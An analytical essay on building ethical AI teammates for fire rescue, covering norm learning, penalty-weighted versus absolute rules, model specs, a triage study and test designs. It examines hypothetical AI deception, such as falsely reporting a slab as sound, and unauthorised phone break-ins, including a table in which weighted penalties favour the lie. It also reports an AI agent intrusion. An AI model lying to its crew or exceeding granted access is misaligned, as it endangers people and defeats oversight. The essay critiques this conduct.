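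People could get the machine to cheat without telling it to by giving it a general goal. A fire chief who might sincerely say that an AI should never falsify a record could do the same by telling one to keep recorded response times under ten minutes, then not asking how it did so.

The researchers also gave written instructions to human agents and to language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The result makes it harder to rely on what people say they want from machines. In the nursing experiments, participants approved of a robot that refused a doctor's order to force medicine on a patient, but people who stand to gain from cheating may prefer a machine that does as it is told.

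## Using people's expectations to design an AI teammate

A designer can't simply build whatever customers want, since some may want help with cheating. But a designer who ignores people's moral views may build an AI that crews refuse to work with. The usual argument for designing to ethical expectations goes roughly like this:

1. People have ethical expectations of an AI teammate, for example that it won't lie to them.
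2. Teams work badly when the AI breaches these expectations.
3. So designers should build AI teammates that meet them.

Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, think that machines in social roles need some moral competence to ensure safety, acceptance and justified trust. But Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, point out that people can trust a use of AI that is neither safe nor ethical, and distrust one that is ethical.

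### Whether the argument works

People do share some expectations. Most participants in the studies of machine wrongdoing objected when a machine hurt someone or treated people unfairly. But Chakraborti and Kambhampati's participants split into two groups over falsely reporting that an area was clear, so a designer who asked a fire crew about such a lie might not get a usable answer.

Even everyday norms vary a good deal. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) describe early research in which people named the norms for ordinary scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Among the eight most common norms, agreement ranged from 21% to 94%. People who didn't mention a norm might still have accepted it if asked, so the lower figures probably understate agreement. Of the things people said one should do, 95% applied to only one scene.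 A crew's expectations during a drill may therefore be a poor guide to what it expects in a real collapse.

There is good evidence that ethical breaches by an AI teammate damage trust, but much less that they damage team performance. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance* (2025), a review of 37 papers, concludes that ethical AI teammates improve how teams work together. For the effect of unethical conduct, however, it cites Schelble and colleagues' experiment, in which trust fell but the team's score did not detectably change.

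A team might even do better because its AI behaves badly. If a lie about a slab gets four people out alive and nobody discovers it, the team has worked well by most measures. A designer who objected to lying only because of its effect on teamwork would have no reason to object to that lie.

Even if everyone on a crew shares an expectation and works badly when the AI breaches it, the AI shouldn't necessarily meet it. The fire service could sometimes change the expectation instead. For example, many people might approve of ranking survivors by guilt, but the fire service could teach crews why the AI won't do this. The people who bear the consequences may also be outside the team. If a firefighter goes missing in the building, his colleagues may well expect the AI to search for him before anyone else, and work badly if it doesn't. The residents under the rubble have as much at stake, but nobody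 on the crew represents them.

### What expectations can still contribute

One reply is that people's expectations are evidence about what is right. The people who will work with a machine may notice things its designers overlook. For example, the care-home residents who objected that nobody could argue with the robot nurse had found a real fault, which a designer could fix by letting patients question the robot. How much an expectation counts as evidence depends on how people formed it. An answer from someone who understands the situation and has nothing to gain is better evidence than a quick reaction to a story, which can depend on how the story is presented. Professional ethicists judged the same traffic violations differently in text and in animation.

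Another reply is about legitimacy. Even if a company's ethicists knew exactly how much risk a crew should take, the firefighters could reasonably complain if nobody had asked them. Hammerschmidt (2025), in *Navigating the Nexus of ethical standards and moral values*, notes that people may not accept ethical standards that conflict with their own values. But acceptance doesn't make a system legitimate, since a crew might accept it only because its makers hid how it works. The fire service would also have to consult a broad sample of the public, because nobody knows who will be in the next building that collapses.

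OpenAI has tried something like this with the rules for its models. In pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and the proposed rules, and their comments led to some changes. The company acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

The most modest reply is to treat people's expectations as a limit on design, not its goal. A designer would look for the system that rescues people best, then reject it if it did something most people find unacceptable. This avoids building an AI to win approval. But the limit could be in the wrong place, since people may reject a useful system just because it is unfamiliar, or tolerate one that treats outsiders badly. Hammerschmidt reports a similar worry that formal standards may set a minimum that falls behind what many individuals already think is right.

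These replies are compatible, and together they support a weaker conclusion than the original argument's. A designer needs a good reason to go against a widely held expectation, and the team's approval isn't a good enough reason to harm someone outside the team.

Hobbs and Li object to the idea of an ethical AI. They argue that attributing ethical behaviour to a machine creates unrealistic expectations, and that designers should aim for the ethical *use* of AI. That seems right when deciding who deserves praise or blame, but it makes little difference to how engineers build the software. "Never report a slab as sound when your readings show it moving" is a requirement for the software's output, and engineers can test it without deciding whether the software has morals.

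### Writing the rules in advance

Designers who want to build an AI with explicit rules first have to decide how to define a rule. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is a preference, because many people do it but nobody demands that others do.

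Norms also vary in strength. English phrases for this range from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues represent the strength of a norm as a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), for a given action in a given context. They also describe a proposal to put a confidence interval around this number to show how widely people follow the norm.

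For the rescue AI, "share a victim's medical history" might score 0.05 on an open radio channel and 0.9 in a private message to the paramedic treating her (these numbers are invented). A rule that left out the context would be wrong in one of these cases.

To use such rules, the AI first has to recognise its context, for example from where it is, who is present and what role it has. It then activates the norms for that context. Norms that prescribe an action give it goals, and norms that prohibit an action rule it out as a way to pursue a goal. When the AI can't satisfy every norm, it looks for the option with the least total violation, where a violation counts for more if the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer.

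An AI teammate would need far too much computation to check every possible action against every norm. Malle and colleagues suggest that it should mainly compare its goals with the short list of things it ought to do in its current context, and ask a person when a goal isn't on the list. The designer of an AI for rescues would have to limit these questions, because a captain can't answer one every minute.

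People can read explicit rules, dispute them and find the one that produced a bad recommendation. But nobody can foresee every case the rules must cover. The rules also depend on the moral understanding of whoever wrote them, as Hammerschmidt points out, and a few developers may share the same blind spots.

### Learning from examples and feedback

An AI could instead learn norms from people. Malle and colleagues list four sources of evidence, each of which leaves gaps:

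| Source of evidence | What an AI could learn at a fire station | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | "Never give names over the radio" | Most norms, because people seldom state them |
| How people behave | Crews tell the captain before they enter | Prohibitions, because nobody can see a firefighter not looting a flat |
| The consequences of behaviour | Waiting for a partner costs time but protects others, so it is probably a norm | Anything that requires understanding people's goals and what they gave up |
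| Approval and disapproval | The captain shouts at someone who skipped a check | Ordinary good conduct, because people rarely praise it |

One common method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people value from what they do. On its own, it can't distinguish what people do for themselves from what they do for the community, or recognise that some norms apply only to certain roles. An AI that watched a classroom might conclude that the teacher keeps breaking rules that apply only to pupils. Another method, reinforcement learning, adjusts behaviour in response to rewards and punishments, which could include people's approval. But the AI would learn a prohibition only by breaking it or seeing someone break it, so a rescue AI might lie about slabs before it learned not to.

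Training on feedback could also encourage deception. If crews rate the AI after each exercise and give higher ratings to quick rescues, a lie that speeds up a rescue will earn a high rating unless the crew finds out. The training would then reward lies that are hard to detect. To avoid this, the people giving feedback would need to see the sensor readings as well as the AI's reports.

Imitating humans also can't show a designer how people want an AI to use abilities humans lack. A human firefighter can't read the location of forty phones at once, so there is no established practice to copy. By Malle and colleagues' definition, there may not be a norm yet, because nobody has had the chance to follow one. People can still have ethical expectations about how an AI should use this ability, but the designer will have to ask them what those are.

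### Combining rules with learning

Malle and colleagues conclude that the safest approach is a hybrid in which designers give the AI a starting set of legal, moral and social norms. The AI then refines these through instruction, observation and feedback, and asks for advice when it is unsure. Hammerschmidt's review also favours combining fixed standards with learning from examples, because fixed standards adapt badly to new situations and learning from examples can generalise in undesirable ways.

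Some of the technical obstacles in the 2019 paper were that machines had trouble recognising what kind of situation they were in and couldn't express the norms they had learned. Language models change part of this problem because they can discuss norms in ordinary English. A company can now write its rules as prose and train a model to follow them, and the model learns much of how to interpret the rules from that training. The remaining difficulty is that a model may break a rule it can explain perfectly.

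With a hybrid, designers must also decide which norms the AI may revise. An AI could reasonably learn that one crew wants short warnings and another wants full explanations. But if it could also learn that a crew doesn't mind lies about slabs, the starting rules would soon stop protecting people.

### Adapting to the team's own ethics

In *Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues propose that an AI should be able to adapt to the ethical ideology of the team it joins. In their model, people and AI systems each bring an ethical ideology to the team, meaning a set of moral views that influences their work. The members form a shared ideology by discussing these views and revealing them through how they work, and the shared ideology then changes the members' own views.

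Adapting an AI teammate to its crew is appealing because crews differ. A volunteer mountain rescue team may accept more risk than a city fire service with a duty to its employees, and an AI that applied one standard to both would annoy one of them. Adapting could also make the AI's advice easier to predict.

One objection to adapting an AI to its team's ideology is that the ideology can be bad. For example, a crew may assume that people in a certain block exaggerate their emergencies, and so search it last. An AI that adapted to this crew would learn to rank the block last too, and its ranking might then seem to confirm the crew's belief. A new crew member could pick up the same habit, but software can spread it to every crew that uses the same updated version.

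Flathmann and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want requirements from outside the team, a common baseline for AI ethics, training for the human members, and checks of the team's conduct against its own standards and external regulations. With these additions, the team's ideology governs only what the external rules leave open. That seems acceptable for how bluntly an AI warns people or how often it repeats itself, but wrong for who gets help first, because a resident's chances shouldn't depend on which crew is on duty.

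### Violations as costs or as limits

After choosing the norms, a designer still has to decide what the AI should do when breaking one would save lives. Malle and colleagues' method assigns each violation a penalty, which the AI can weigh against other penalties. The alternative is to forbid some violations regardless of the benefit.

Suppose four people are alive in the basement and six firefighters are available. The AI can make one of three recommendations. All the numbers are invented, and the scores are in lives.

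- **Support the slab, then dig.** This is slow, and each trapped person has a 50% chance of survival. The AI violates nothing.
- **Read the residents' phones, then support the slab and dig.** Without permission, the AI breaks into the phones to find out exactly where people are. Each person's chance rises to 70%.
- **Say that the slab is sound.** The crew digs at once, and each trapped person has a 90% chance. But each firefighter has a 5% chance of being killed, and none of them knows it.

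The designer decides that breaking into the phones is as bad as losing 0.3 lives and that the lie is as bad as losing 0.5. The benefit column already includes the risk to the crew, so the 0.5 covers only the deception.

| Recommendation | Benefit: expected survivors minus expected crew deaths | Cost of violation | Score with costs | Score if lying is forbidden | Score if lying and break-ins are forbidden |
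|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the slab | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| Read the phones | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | **2.5** | Excluded |
| Say the slab is sound | 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3 | 0.5 | **2.8** | Excluded | Excluded |

If violations carry weighted penalties, the AI lies. If the designer forbids lying, it reads the phones, and if the designer forbids both, it supports the slab. The designer could also prevent the lie by raising its penalty above 0.8, but that threshold applies only to this case. With forty people in the basement and the same chances of survival, the lie would save 7.7 more lives than reading the phones, and a penalty of 0.8 would be far too small to prevent it.

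A designer can't easily use surveys to set the right penalty for each violation. A crew might say that lying is "forbidden" and breaking into phones is "frowned upon", which ranks the two violations but doesn't show how many lives would justify either one. The designer could ask for that number directly, but many people would probably refuse to answer or give a different number a week later. Absolute limits fit some of the evidence on how people judge. In the workplace study, a good result barely improved people's opinion of a colleague who had taken an illegal drug.

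The case against absolute limits is that they lead to more deaths. The AI estimates that forbidding the lie loses 0.5 lives when four people are trapped and 7.7 when forty are. A strict consequentialist would object to forbidding it, and would have a point if the estimates were reliable. But the AI might have overestimated the survivors' chances or underestimated the danger of the slab, and the crew can't correct an error that the AI has hidden from them. The calculation also leaves out later rescues, in which a crew that has discovered the lie may ignore a true report.

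A limit can also make an AI look for better options. The AI could report the moving slab, estimate the risk at one in twenty and ask for volunteers. If all six agree, the benefit is the same 3.3 lives with no deception. The lie would save more lives only if the crew would refuse to go in after hearing the truth, and it would do so by taking that choice away from them.

Absolute limits need careful wording. If the AI is 60% sure that the slab is moving, it's unclear whether calling the slab sound is a lie. A limit that required the AI to report its readings and its confidence would be easier to apply. The AI should also have a fallback for when every option breaches a limit, such as giving the captain the facts without a recommendation.

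Engineers can enforce some limits with a separate program. Hobbs and Li describe this as run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor that people fully understand checks the output of a complicated controller and changes it when necessary. One such monitor on F-16 fighter jets takes over from the pilot to prevent a crash into the ground, and is credited with saving 13 pilots. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so it acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. They had reason to be careful, because a pilot in one study thought a single mistake would probably make pilots switch such a system off.

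A similar monitor could block any report that a slab is sound if the sensor readings contradicted it. Writing a monitor for unfairness would be much harder, because no sensor measures whether the order of a search treats people equally.

### What AI companies ask of their own models

Some AI companies now publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out goals that include empowering users and preventing serious harm, and a chain of command for cases where these conflict. Since September 2025, the order of authority has run from Root down through System, Developer and User to Guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root rule. If a fire service built its rescue AI on such a model, the service would probably be the developer and the captain the user, so the service's instructions would outrank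 hers.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. It says models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. Under this approach, an AI shouldn't ignore the captain merely because it calculates that doing so would save more people.

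The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's own judgement. It absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and leaves the model to weigh most other harms case by case. The model may refuse an instruction that it finds seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. An AI built this way would be allowed to decline to help sedate a man who refuses to leave, but not to pretend to agree and then give the crew the wrong dose.

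The two documents seem to differ most on deception. Anthropic's treats honesty as almost absolute. It rules out white lies and true statements chosen to create a false impression, which would include the misleading explanation of a route that most of Chakraborti and Kambhampati's participants accepted. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses an older version of OpenAI's document, in which "Do not lie" was a User-level rule. Developers can override rules at that level, so a fire service might have been able to authorise a comforting lie to a trapped man.

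Under OpenAI's September 2025 update, an agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including its costs and intermediate goals. It should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. By this standard, the AI that broke into residents' phones did wrong even if it found survivors, because the captain never agreed to the break-in. Her agreement would have satisfied the rule about scope, even though the phones belong to the residents. Protecting the residents would take a separate rule about privacy or harm to others.

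Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and its agents broke into Hugging Face about ten months after it published the principle about scope.

### A triage study of who should decide

Designers also have to decide how much to leave to the AI. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated hospital during a pandemic. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. The 21 participants, who had no medical background, each played a doctor and assigned 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds available.

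Each participant first did the task alone, then worked with an AI in three ways, in random order. In one, the AI gave information and advice. In another, the participant assigned some of the patients to it. In the third, the AI handled all the patients by itself, following instructions fixed in advance. The researchers wanted to measure "meaningful human control", which they divided into feeling in control, keeping the team within official guidelines, and making the team act on one's own moral values.

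Teams followed the guidelines best when the participant and the AI divided the patients between them, and next best when the AI only advised. When the AI decided alone, teams did not follow the guidelines detectably better than participants working without it. More simulated patients survived when the AI advised or shared the work than when it decided alone.

This supports keeping people involved, but the comparison also depends on how good this AI was. It couldn't adapt when circumstances changed, while some participants seem to have saved beds for sicker patients who might arrive later. A better program might have matched them. The expert who judged the decisions, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience, assessed each patient separately without knowing how many beds were left, so saving a bed could count as a breach of the guidelines even if it was wise.

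Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the designs, although the abstract states that they could exercise more control when the AI advised or shared the work. Even participants who had no say over individual patients did not report clearly less control than those who decided every case, but with only about 20 people, the experiment could have missed a difference. Participants did feel less moral burden when the AI decided for them. A fire service should therefore check whether captains can actually stop a bad recommendation, not just ask whether they feel in control.

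The attempt to build participants' values into the AI failed. Participants said whether a patient's age, gender, marital status or profession should affect priority, and the software added their answers to the AI in the two designs where the AI made decisions. The researchers then scored each decision as consistent with the participant's values, inconsistent or unrelated. The average score was close to zero in every design.

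Van den Bosch and colleagues think that their questions were too simple to make people reflect. That may be true, but the scores were also near zero when the AI, which was programmed with the participants' answers, decided alone. Perhaps the medical facts outweighed these answers, or the scoring was too crude to detect their effect. Either way, a designer who surveys a crew and programs the results into an AI can't assume it will act on the crew's values.

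### Testing an agent by type of violation

Before an AI joins a crew, its designer could test how people respond when it violates different principles. The test needs a separate group for each type of violation, such as lying about a slab, leaking medical details, searching in an unfair order, ignoring an evacuation order or breaking into phones. One more group should see an honest mistake, and another should see no fault. Outsiders should rate several scenarios of each violation for harm, so that the designer can compare equally harmful lies and leaks.

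A session in a simulator could then run as follows:

1. The participant studies the building and chooses where to dig before hearing from the AI.
2. The AI gives its recommendation, and the participant makes a final choice. This happens several times, with no violations.
3. The AI commits the violation for that group, and the participant finds out.
4. The AI gives more advice, some of it good and some bad. Some of it concerns facts, such as where a voice is coming from, and some concerns values, such as how much risk the crew should take.
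5. The participant rates how ethical the AI's action was, and rates performance trust and moral trust on separate scales that allow the answer "does not fit".

Researchers can detect overreliance like that in the drone experiments by recording each participant's first choice and including bad advice. Half of the participants should give their ratings before they receive the later advice, because people who have just called an AI unethical may feel they ought to stop following it.

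The number of participants limits how small a difference the test can detect. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points, as in the earlier example, would take about 2,800 people across the seven groups, and few designers could recruit that many firefighters. About 64 per group, or 448 in total, would be enough to detect a difference of 0.75 points. A designer could look for smaller differences in an online vignette study and use the simulator for larger ones. The online study should include members of the public, since they might be the ones trapped.

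Separate measures are useful because they point to different changes in the design:

| Result after a violation | A possible explanation | What the designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicality ratings fall, but people still follow the AI's bad advice | They disapprove but have no alternative, or can't tell that the advice is bad | Block the violation in software, and give the crew another way to check the advice |
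| Moral trust falls, but performance trust doesn't | They doubt the AI's motives and not its skill | Let it keep mapping, but leave decisions about risk to the captain |
| Both kinds of trust fall, and people reject good advice too | They have written the AI off | Withdraw it until engineers have fixed the cause and can show the crew the results |
| Nothing changes | They accept the violation, or the scenario didn't work | Ask them why, and consult the people whom the violation would harm |

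The last result is the easiest to misuse. Even if a crew doesn't mind the AI leaking residents' medical details, the residents still have a right to privacy.

The designer also needs to know how often the AI would commit each violation when its behavior isn't scripted. The designer can measure this in simulated building collapses, as long as lying would speed up the rescue in some of them. If the AI never hides a danger in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. It could be higher if real buildings differ from the simulated ones.
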